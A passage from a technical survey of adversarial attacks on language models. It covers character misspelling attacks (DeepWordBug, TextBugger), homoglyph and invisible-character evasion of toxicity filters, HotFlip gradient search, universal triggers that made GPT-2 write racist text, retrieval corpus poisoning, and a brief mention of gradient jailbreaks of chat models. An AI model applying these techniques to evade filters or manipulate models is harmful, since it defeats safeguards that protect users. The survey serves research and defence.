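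Their average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. An ordinary mean of the same results falls by 29% for Gemini and 45% for the small model. These drops are still large, but they vary widely between tests. Gemini's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the closest of these to AddSent's original task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on that test. The filter for bad distractors removed 2.7% of the data, but it screened for passages that would help the model, not for ones that might reasonably mislead a careful reader.

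Lee and colleagues found that accuracy under distraction fell as the models' chains of reasoning grew longer. They also found that giving models tools helped on clean problems but hurt on noisy ones.

Irrelevant rules do less harm in logic puzzles, and strong models handle them well. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 to each puzzle. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped by 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had smaller declines. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on four-step deductions. Most still did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including gpt-oss-20b, made no errors with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *GSM-Noise* that closed models were more robust than open ones on arithmetic.

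For many models, the similarity of distractors still matters more than their number. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on mathematics fell from 87.8% with dissimilar distractors to 79.7% with similar ones, and on analogies from 52.3% to 21.0%. Going from one distractor to 50 lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on mathematics by only 1.5 points, though it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 30.5. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that when a model has to find an answer among many retrieved passages, the first 10% of hard (misleading) distractors cause a disproportionate share of the total loss in performance. In arithmetic, errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, and *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that the exponent is higher for problems with more steps.

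Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, divide a model's internal computation into recognising the type of problem, planning the operations, attaching numbers to them and calculating. They found that an irrelevant clause corrupts the planning stage. This fits the soap problem, where Codex multiplied correctly but multiplied the wrong things.

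Training models to ignore distractors remains difficult. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on examples with distractors, its average score with hard negatives fell from 24.6 to 16.7, apparently because it lost other abilities. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and an extra reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

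## Misspelled and look-alike characters

Some attacks alter the letters inside words, whereas Jia and Liang only added text and left the original words unchanged. Spammers used the same method when they wrote "vi@gra", relying on readers to recognise the word anyway. Two of the best-known attacks of this kind are DeepWordBug, introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), and *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018).

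### Choosing the words and misspelling them

DeepWordBug is a score-based attack with two steps. It first ranks the words of a text by how much the victim's answer depends on them. The simplest of its four scores replaces word xᵢ with the victim's token for unknown words and measures how far the probability F of the current label falls:

score(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

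Two other scores suit recurrent networks, which read a text in order. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" is the probability for "This is definitely my favorite" minus the probability for "This is definitely my". The tail score is the probability for "favorite restaurant" minus the probability for "restaurant". The fourth score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores.

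The attack then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Artist" becomes "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". It stops when it reaches a fixed limit on letter edits, which was 30 in the main experiments.

TextBugger has a white-box version, which ranks words by gradients, and a score-based version. The score-based version sends each sentence to the victim model separately and starts with the one that most strongly supports the current label. It ranks the words in that sentence by deleting each in turn, then tries five changes to the top word. If that word is "foolish", it can insert a space ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two letters ("fooilsh"), replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one that has a similar embedding ("silly").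 The attack keeps the change that lowers the label's probability most and moves on to the next word. It stops when the label flips, or gives up if an automatic measure of similarity to the original text falls to 0.8.

### What one wrong letter does

A word-level model's dictionary contains "beautiful" but not "beuatiful", so the model represents the misspelling with the one embedding it uses for all unknown words and can't use what it learned about "beautiful". Misspellings rarely turn into other real words, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a model's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words.

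BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces by finding the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cutting it off, and repeating the search on the remainder. If the vocabulary contains "beautiful" and the pieces "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", the correct spelling matches a single entry. For the misspelling "beuatiful", the longest match is "be", and the remainder splits into "ua", "ti" and "ful". The model then receives four embeddings, learned mostly from other words, instead of the one for "beautiful".

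In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that splitting a misspelled word into word pieces was less safe than replacing it with a single unknown token, even though word pieces preserve some of the word. They tried every permitted edit to each film review, stopping if one changed the model's answer. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

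| What the model reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Letters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Words and letters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT was the most accurate model before the attack, but after one edit its accuracy fell well below the word-level model's. A word-level model treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word. BERT splits words into pieces, and different misspellings can produce different sequences of pieces, which gives the attacker many more chances to find a harmful one. The edits seldom affected the meaning. In a check of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a model, 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

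### Results on test models and commercial services

DeepWordBug reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3% on AG's News and from 96.4% to 25.8% on spam detection, using 30 edits and the tail score. Across eight datasets, the LSTM lost 68% of its accuracy on average, and a character-level convolutional network lost 48% with the simplest score.

Gao and colleagues point out that 30 edits changed only 16% of the words in the spam dataset. But those emails average 190 words, while the AG's News items average 41, so 30 one-letter edits would misspell about three-quarters of a typical news item. Misspelling words at random lowered the model's accuracy on AG's News by only about a point, which is surprisingly little if most words really became unknown.

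The spam result is also weak because DeepWordBug was better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at getting spam through, which is what a spammer wants. This happened because about 70% of the unknown words in that dataset occur in spam, so the model had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam.

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on commercial services. The table gives their results for IMDB film reviews and for toxic comments from Wikipedia. The last column shows how often TextBugger's examples still worked after a Microsoft spell checker had corrected them.

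| Victim | Task | DeepWordBug success (10% of words changed) | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed | TextBugger success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Sentiment | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | Sentiment | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | Sentiment | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | Sentiment | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
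| Facebook fastText | Sentiment | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 21.1% |
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| IBM Classifier | Toxicity | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | Toxicity | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | Toxicity | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | Toxicity | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

Changing 1.2% of an average IMDB review, or two or three words, was enough to fool Amazon's service every time. TextBugger probably did better mainly because it compares several changes to each word and keeps the most damaging, whereas DeepWordBug picks a misspelling at random. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

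Readers gave the original label to 94.9% of TextBugger's altered texts and 95.5% of unaltered texts. They noticed only 30% of the added errors, and also missed most of the errors already in the texts.

TextBugger sometimes changes much of a text. In the tests reported in *ReinforceBug* (2021), it altered more than 59% of the words on average. It also altered almost 98% of the web addresses in a set of tweets, which would make a scam message useless to the scammer because its link would no longer work.

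### Typos without an attacker

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and put one into a text wherever a word had a recorded misspelling. They also made artificial typos, such as swapping two letters in every word of at least four letters or replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. They introduced both kinds of error without searching for harmful ones.

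BLEU measures translation quality by scoring overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Nematus, a leading system that used word pieces, scored 34.2 on clean German text, 10.7 with natural errors, 3.4 with swapped letters and 0.6 with keyboard typos. The artificial typos look much more damaging partly because there were more of them, since natural errors were available for only about 40% of the German words. A German speaker easily translated a passage with scrambled letters that the systems failed to translate.

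Random typos do much more damage in translation than in DeepWordBug's AG's News test because a translation system has to translate every word. A classifier can often find the topic from a few intact words, so an attacker has to work out which words matter.

Spelling correction helped Google Translate only a little. It raised the BLEU score on French with natural errors from 16.7 to 21.4, against 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the score on Czech, where the checker often suggested many possible word forms. Training on typos works better, but mainly for the kind of typo in the training data. One French model trained on keyboard typos scored 29.8 on them and only 13.2 on natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) got better results on natural errors by training on a mixture of artificial ones, which recovered between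 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the lost BLEU.

### Look-alike letters

Many symbols resemble ordinary letters, but a model has no built-in way to detect the resemblance. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) presents VIPER, an attack that swaps each character for a look-alike with probability p, without querying the victim model. In its easy version, every letter has one substitute, the same letter with an accent or similar mark. A harder version uses Unicode character names, so "a" can become any symbol whose name describes it as a small letter A.

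VIPER, which replaces characters with look-alikes, has two versions. Six people tried to restore the original sentences, and they got at least 93% of characters right even when 80% had been replaced. They found one version much easier than the other and hardly more difficult than clean text, but the two harmed the models about equally. Software that labels parts of speech fell below 60% of its normal performance when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters.

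Toxicity detection was less affected, because VIPER alters characters at random and often misses the important words. In one insulting comment, the model's toxicity score fell from 3.29 to 0.11 when VIPER added marks to important words, but in another the score barely changed when VIPER altered only the word "he". An attacker who disguised only the offensive words would probably reduce detection far more with fewer changes.

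The simplest defence turns each unusual character back into the standard letter it most resembles. This almost completely undid the easy version of the attack but was less reliable against the harder one. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) criticises Eger and colleagues for measuring resemblance pixel by pixel, which misses look-alikes of a different size or position. The criticism applies mostly to their defences, since they did not use the pixel comparison to attack the models.

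### Invisible characters

Readers can usually see an accent, but some changes to a text's underlying code do not show on the screen at all. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used four kinds:

- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, which take up no room.
- **Homoglyphs**, which are different characters with the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".
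- **Reorderings**, which use the control characters for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts to display text in a different order from the stored one.
- **Deletions**, which add a character and then a backspace that removes it from view.

Replacing one Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike made Google Translate translate the word as the Russian for "father". Deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Storing digits in reverse order while displaying them correctly made a translation system turn "Send money to account 1234" into a French instruction to pay account 4321.

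Look-alike characters work in much the same way as misspellings. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that they are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer produces unknown tokens or the wrong pieces. The attacker decides where to put them with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best. One such change greatly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most of them useless. All the systems tested, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, were vulnerable to at least three variants of the attack.

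*Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months earlier, had already used zero-width characters against commercial text services. It notes that criminals were hiding them in web addresses in 2018 to get phishing emails past Microsoft's filters. Search engines were also vulnerable. A Google search for "The meaning of life" found about 990 million pages, but none when the phrase contained 250 invisible characters. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on Google and Bing in *Boosting Big Brother*.

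An adversarial example is almost certainly valid if it looks the same to the reader as the original text. Such changes are easy to remove in principle, since a program can delete invisible characters, map look-alikes to standard letters, or render the text as an image and read it back. Deleting every control character is not always acceptable, though, because documents that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English may need some of them.

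### Correcting the text before the model reads it

The obvious defense against all these attacks is to repair the text before the model processes it. Gao and colleagues ran the text through an ordinary autocorrector before giving it to an LSTM, which raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack from 12–15% to 62–82%, depending on the type of misspelling. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word instead of one, accuracy recovered only to 34%.

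Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to recognise misspelled words from their context. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. Swapping the inner letters, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful", therefore does not change the representation. When the recogniser cannot identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

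The neutral word worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy under one-edit attacks from 45.8% to 75.0%, at the cost of two points on clean reviews. The second recogniser identified more words correctly but gave BERT slightly less protection, at 73.0%. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues define a recogniser's sensitivity as the average, over many sentences, of

u / n

where n is the number of misspelled versions of a sentence and u is the number of different inputs that reach the classifier after correction. For models that read letters or word pieces, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words through and 11.3% when it used the neutral word. A low value leaves the attacker with few distinct outcomes to choose from, even if some of the corrections are wrong.

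Training BERT on misspelled examples barely helped, and its accuracy under attack was only 47.0%. Li and colleagues had reported much better results from such training, but they tested their retrained models on examples made to fool other versions, whereas Pruthi and colleagues searched for new misspellings for each model. The spelling-check results for TextBugger have the same limitation, because its examples were designed for models without a checker. An attacker who knew about the checker could choose changes it would miss, such as whole-word replacements, of which it corrected fewer than 10%.

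*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduced an attack called Charmer, which succeeded on about 97% of texts against each of two models, with an average of about 1.6 letter edits. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded on 62% and 49% in the same comparison. Part of the difference probably comes from their rules for keeping words readable, which barred edits to first and last letters, very common words, and words of fewer than four letters. They tested their recogniser only on attacks that followed these rules, so their results may overstate how well it protects against a less restricted attacker.

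### Other scripts

The small changes an attacker can make to a text depend on its script. In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) attacked four models in 12 Indian languages. They changed one letter in each chosen word, replacing it with a similar-looking, similar-sounding or random letter. The figures are accuracies in per cent on sentiment analysis, averaged over the languages.

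| Model | No attack | Similar look | Similar sound | Random letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 93.7 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| MuRIL | 85.5 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| XLM-R | 81.4 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| mBERT | 63.6 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 8.2 |

The attacks changed between 7% and 18% of the words. Random letters did the most harm, probably because they give the attacker more options for each word. Similar sounds likewise offer more options than similar shapes. Changes based on similar sounds or shapes were still damaging, and they are more like the errors that people and text-scanning software make.

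Tibetan words consist of one or more syllables separated by a small mark. In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024) replaced whole syllables with others that have similar embeddings. This is closer to replacing words with synonyms than to misspelling them, though a similar embedding does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Accuracy fell by 33 to 39 points on news classification and by 22 to 27 points on sentiment.

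The reported success rates, between 64% and 76%, are too high to match those falls in accuracy. An attack with a 64% success rate should lower the accuracy of a model that is right about 75% of the time by 48 points, but the smaller sentiment model lost 22. Most likely, the attack also ran on texts the model already got wrong, and changed some of those answers to the right one. If so, the fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage than the success rate.

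Arabic writers usually leave out the marks that indicate short vowels. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, inserted these marks into tweets and reduced the accuracy of some models by 92%. The models had learned to judge sentiment from tweets without vowel marks, which may explain much of the drop. Removing the marks before classification would probably prevent most of the damage. A different vowel can turn an Arabic word into another word, so the inserted marks may have changed the meaning of some tweets.

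## HotFlip and the use of gradients to choose words

An attacker who can only query the victim model has to test changes one at a time, as DeepWordBug does. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a white-box attack that uses the model's gradient to choose both where to edit and what to substitute. Later researchers reused its method of estimating a replacement's effect from the gradient in attacks on many kinds of model, and for some purposes other than attacks.

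### One gradient for every possible swap

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Let e be the embedding of one token in the text, L the loss on the correct label, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to e. If e moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by about d · ∇L, where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. HotFlip considers only jumps that end on a real token. Replacing e with e′ is a jump of e′ − e, which gives

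change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Suppose a review contains the word "good", whose embedding is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient there is (−2, 1). There are three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Embedding | Jump from "good" | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.1) | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| decent | (0.5, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.4) | +1.40 | +0.17 |
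| great | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.1) | −0.90 | −1.41 |

For "decent", the estimate is (−0.5)(−2) + (0.4)(1) = 1.4, the highest of the three, so the attack would choose it. The last column assumes that the loss curves downwards, so that the true change is the estimate minus three times the squared length of the jump. "Fine" would then be the better choice. The gradient measures only the slope at "good", not how the slope changes further away, and "decent" is the furthest of the three.

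Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate using one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character is present. Changing character a to b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. When the model looks up its embeddings in a table, both forms give the same result.

A news item of 240 characters, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, allows 16,560 single-character swaps. Measuring the effect of each swap exactly would take 16,560 runs of the model. HotFlip needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient at every position.

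The attack can also insert and delete characters. An insertion pushes the later letters of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip scores it as a series of swaps. It divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, because otherwise a long series would score higher just for its length.

### Several flips in a row

One flip is often not enough to fool the model. A greedy attack makes the flip with the highest estimate, computes a new gradient on the changed text, and repeats. But the best first flip may not be part of the best pair, so HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several versions of the text at once. With a beam of ten, each round extends all ten versions with promising flips and keeps the ten best results. A version's score is the sum of the estimates for its flips, each computed on the text just before that flip.

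Ten rounds with a beam of ten take about 100 forward and backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly for every version of the 240-character item would take over 1.6 million forward passes.

### Results on news and film reviews

HotFlip's main target was a network that reads text character by character and sorts AG's News items into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and each change had to produce a word outside the model's vocabulary so that it would not turn one real word into another. With a beam size of ten, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of items even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or roughly ten in a typical item. In one example, changing a single letter, "mood" to "mooP", moved an item about Soweto from World, at 57% confidence, to Science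 and Technology, at 95%.

The altered items remained easy to read. Crowdworkers classified 600 items, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Because the attack was fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. To save more time, they applied all the top-ranked flips at once after a single backward pass, changing 20% of the characters. They compared this training with two other kinds.

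| Added to the training data | Errors on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Letter changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples gave the best protection and slightly improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the attack's beam search, which is stronger than the shortcut used in training. Both the training and the test used only swaps, so the figures do not cover insertions or deletions.

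A character-level model computes an embedding for any string, including a misspelling, and that embedding may be close to that of the wrong word. The attacked model placed "loral", a misspelling of "local", near "moral" and "coral", and "owered", a misspelling of "lowered", near "powered".

HotFlip was much less effective when it replaced whole words. To keep the meaning of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also barred changes to very common words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word changes, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse" made the model classify a scathing review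 as positive.

### How often the estimate is wrong

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of possible swaps with each swap's true effect in a search system. The top-ranked swap was the best one only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. This is far better than chance with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but the top-ranked swap is still unreliable.

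The usual remedy is to treat the ranking as a shortlist and run the model on each candidate. *White-to-Black* (2019) did this for a model that detects toxic comments, in a slower variant called HotFlip+. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much this helps. They changed up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages to raise the next-token prediction loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The loss was 3.92 on clean text, 8.91 when they used only the top-ranked candidate, and 11.65 when they checked 100 candidates.

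Random replacements raised it to 8.52, so using only the gradient's first choice was hardly better than choosing at random. The comparison slightly disadvantages the gradient method, because the attack discarded any replacement that failed to raise the loss and so may have made fewer changes. With a shortlist of 50, the attack beat random replacement on all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two newer Qwen2.5 models).

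*GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, instead limits the error by considering only candidates close to the current token, where a linear estimate is most accurate. HotFlip's similarity rule for whole words was meant to preserve meaning, but it probably reduced the error too.

### One phrase for every input

HotFlip runs a new search for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a single short phrase, called a universal trigger, that causes a chosen error when added to any text. Someone with no technical skill and no access to the victim model could then use the phrase.

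The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to score every token in the vocabulary. Because the attack is targeted, the search looks for the tokens that most reduce the loss on the wrong label the attacker has chosen. It then runs the model on the best candidates, keeps the most effective, and moves on to the next batch.

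In the sentiment test, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words, since adding "awful" to a review might change the correct answer. Their search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

The effect on textual entailment was even larger. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on true entailments from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.50% on three models, one of which was not used in the search. On examples where the second sentence contradicted the first, the five best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

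These triggers work largely because of a flaw in the training data, where certain words occur far more often with one label than with the others. "Nobody" has the strongest statistical association with contradiction of any word in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues found that they could skip the gradient and add other words strongly associated with contradiction. "No" reduced one model's accuracy on entailments to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

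Some of these examples may not be valid, because "nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found the same problem with triggers against a fact-checking model. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither", and the most damaging one reversed the meaning of the claims. "Championship", which also brought entailment accuracy below 1%, is less of a concern, but even a harmless word can add something that the first sentence doesn't support.

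For question answering, Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on BiDAF, one of the models that Jia and Liang had attacked. They put a false answer inside the trigger and counted the attack as a success only when the model gave exactly that answer.

| Question type | False answer | Success with the answer alone | Success with the full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Donald Trump | 13.8% | 48.3% |
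| When | January 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | New York | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | A violent phrase | 0.6% | 31.6% |

The words around the answer matter, but a trigger can still work with a different answer. One trigger succeeded 40.8% of the time with "Jeff Dean" in place of "Donald Trump". BiDAF selected answers mostly by whether their type fit the question. With every question cut to its first word, such as "who?", the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time.

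The paper's abstract reports a 72% success rate on "why" questions. That figure is for a different model, which the researchers queried while removing words from the trigger to find the most effective version. The same procedure had success rates of 51% for "where", 43% for "when" and 9% for "who".

The last test was on GPT-2. The search looked for a trigger that would make 30 racist statements more likely, and it produced a nonsensical sequence of six tokens. Given this trigger, the model wrote explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. A version three times as large, which had not been used in the search, did so in 58 of 100. This stretches the definition of an adversarial example, since there is no single correct way to continue a text, but the test showed that the method could steer what a model writes as well as which label it assigns.

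### The same search with other aims

The same search can also find text that makes a model give the right answer. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to test what masked language models have learned, without training them further. They placed a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank in a row, and chose triggers that made the model fill the blank with a word associated with the correct label. As in the attacks, they used the gradient to shortlist candidates, then ran the model on each one.

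The best trigger for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand and 96.7% after conventional training on the task. With AutoPrompt's prompts, BERT completed 43.3% of factual statements correctly, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompt from earlier work. The comparison somewhat favours AutoPrompt, which could learn from up to 1,000 example facts of each type. Shin and colleagues kept common answers out of the triggers so that the prompts would not simply supply them to the model.

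These results show that meaningless text can improve a model's performance as well as harm it. The same procedure finds one string that sharply lowers a model's accuracy on reviews and another that raises it close to that of a trained classifier.

Attackers can also use HotFlip against the many search engines that turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers best match the query. An attacker can plant a passage and use HotFlip's estimate to replace its tokens until it matches a wide range of queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cut the time to produce one 50-token passage from four hours to 15 minutes by averaging the queries in advance. With ten planted passages among 2.7 million, at least one reached the top 20 for about 97% of test questions on one system, but for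 only 3% on another. Passages made for one system worked poorly on others.

Success rates in this work depend heavily on the size of the collection. In the reproduction, a single passage reached the top 20 for about 1% of questions on a system called ANCE. Su and colleagues report 81% on the same system with an improved search, 15 points more than with HotFlip, but they tested on a sample of 10,000 passages.

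Two papers from 2026 use this kind of search for milder purposes. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* uses it to make harder tests for translation systems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses HotFlip to alter a model's written reasoning so that a competitor who trains on it gets a worse model.

### A distribution in place of a search

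*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, an attack that avoids the jump between embeddings. For each position in the text, GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, then feeds the victim model an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. If a position is 70% "good", 20% "decent" and 10% "great", the embeddings in the earlier example average to (0.94, 0.57). The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

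Because an average of several words is not a text, GBDA uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and sharpens the result so that each position comes close to a single token during the search. After the search, the attack draws complete texts from the distribution until one fools the victim model.

This design lets the attacker put the constraints into the quantity that the search minimises:

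attack loss + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

The second term of GBDA's objective comes from a language model, and the third compares embeddings that take context into account. The two λ values weight these terms. GBDA changed "The European Commission" to "Thecom Commission" without the second term and to "The eurozone Union" with it.

GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. It also worked as a transfer attack, in which texts drawn from a distribution optimised on GPT-2 lowered BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, using only BERT's final label.

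The similarity term did not reliably preserve meaning. In one entailment example, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value", which means almost the opposite. In another, "loops of worry" became "loops of hell". In a news item about the number of personal computers, "computers" became "consumers", and the model changed its label from Science to Business, which is arguably correct for the new text. Guo and colleagues report high automatic similarity scores but no test with readers, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from texts whose correct label had changed.

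GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It is also wasteful, since a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 require 1.5 million adjustable numbers to find perhaps two or three changes. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) returned to changing the embeddings directly, taking gradient steps and projecting the results back onto real tokens.

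### Chat models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied token-gradient search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They showed that safety training had not removed the weakness that HotFlip exploits, and that an idea first tested on misspelled news items still worked on much larger, general-purpose systems. Their work also shifted researchers' attention from making classifiers assign wrong labels to making chat models answer requests they should refuse, and papers on chat models now far outnumber those on text classifiers.

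### Triggers that read more naturally

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. Song and colleagues tried to produce less conspicuous triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020). In May 2026, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* that adds two filters to the 2019 search.

The search by Wallace and colleagues first suggests 100 candidates for each of three positions. The first filter keeps only words that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search of width five then builds the phrase word by word and scores it by

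classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

where perplexity measures how improbable GPT-2 finds the phrase. Perplexity can reach 100,000 and the classifier loss only about 5, so the small multiplier puts them on a similar scale. The added 5 is the same for every phrase and does not affect the ranking.

| Search | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
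| Random candidates, no filters | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| 2019 search | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| 2019 search with both filters | 4% | 12.1% |

The new triggers read better. "Irredeemably disgusting garbage" made the classifier label positive reviews as negative, and "wondrously radiant vitality" did the reverse. The paper says the method outperforms the 2019 search, but it does so only on positive reviews.

A more serious problem is that these triggers express sentiment, which Wallace and colleagues had ruled out. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film is at best mixed, and a reader might well call it negative. Even "bad bad bad", which required no search, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 37.8%. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ask readers to label the altered reviews, so their accuracy figures do not distinguish the model's mistakes from reasonable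 changes in its predictions.

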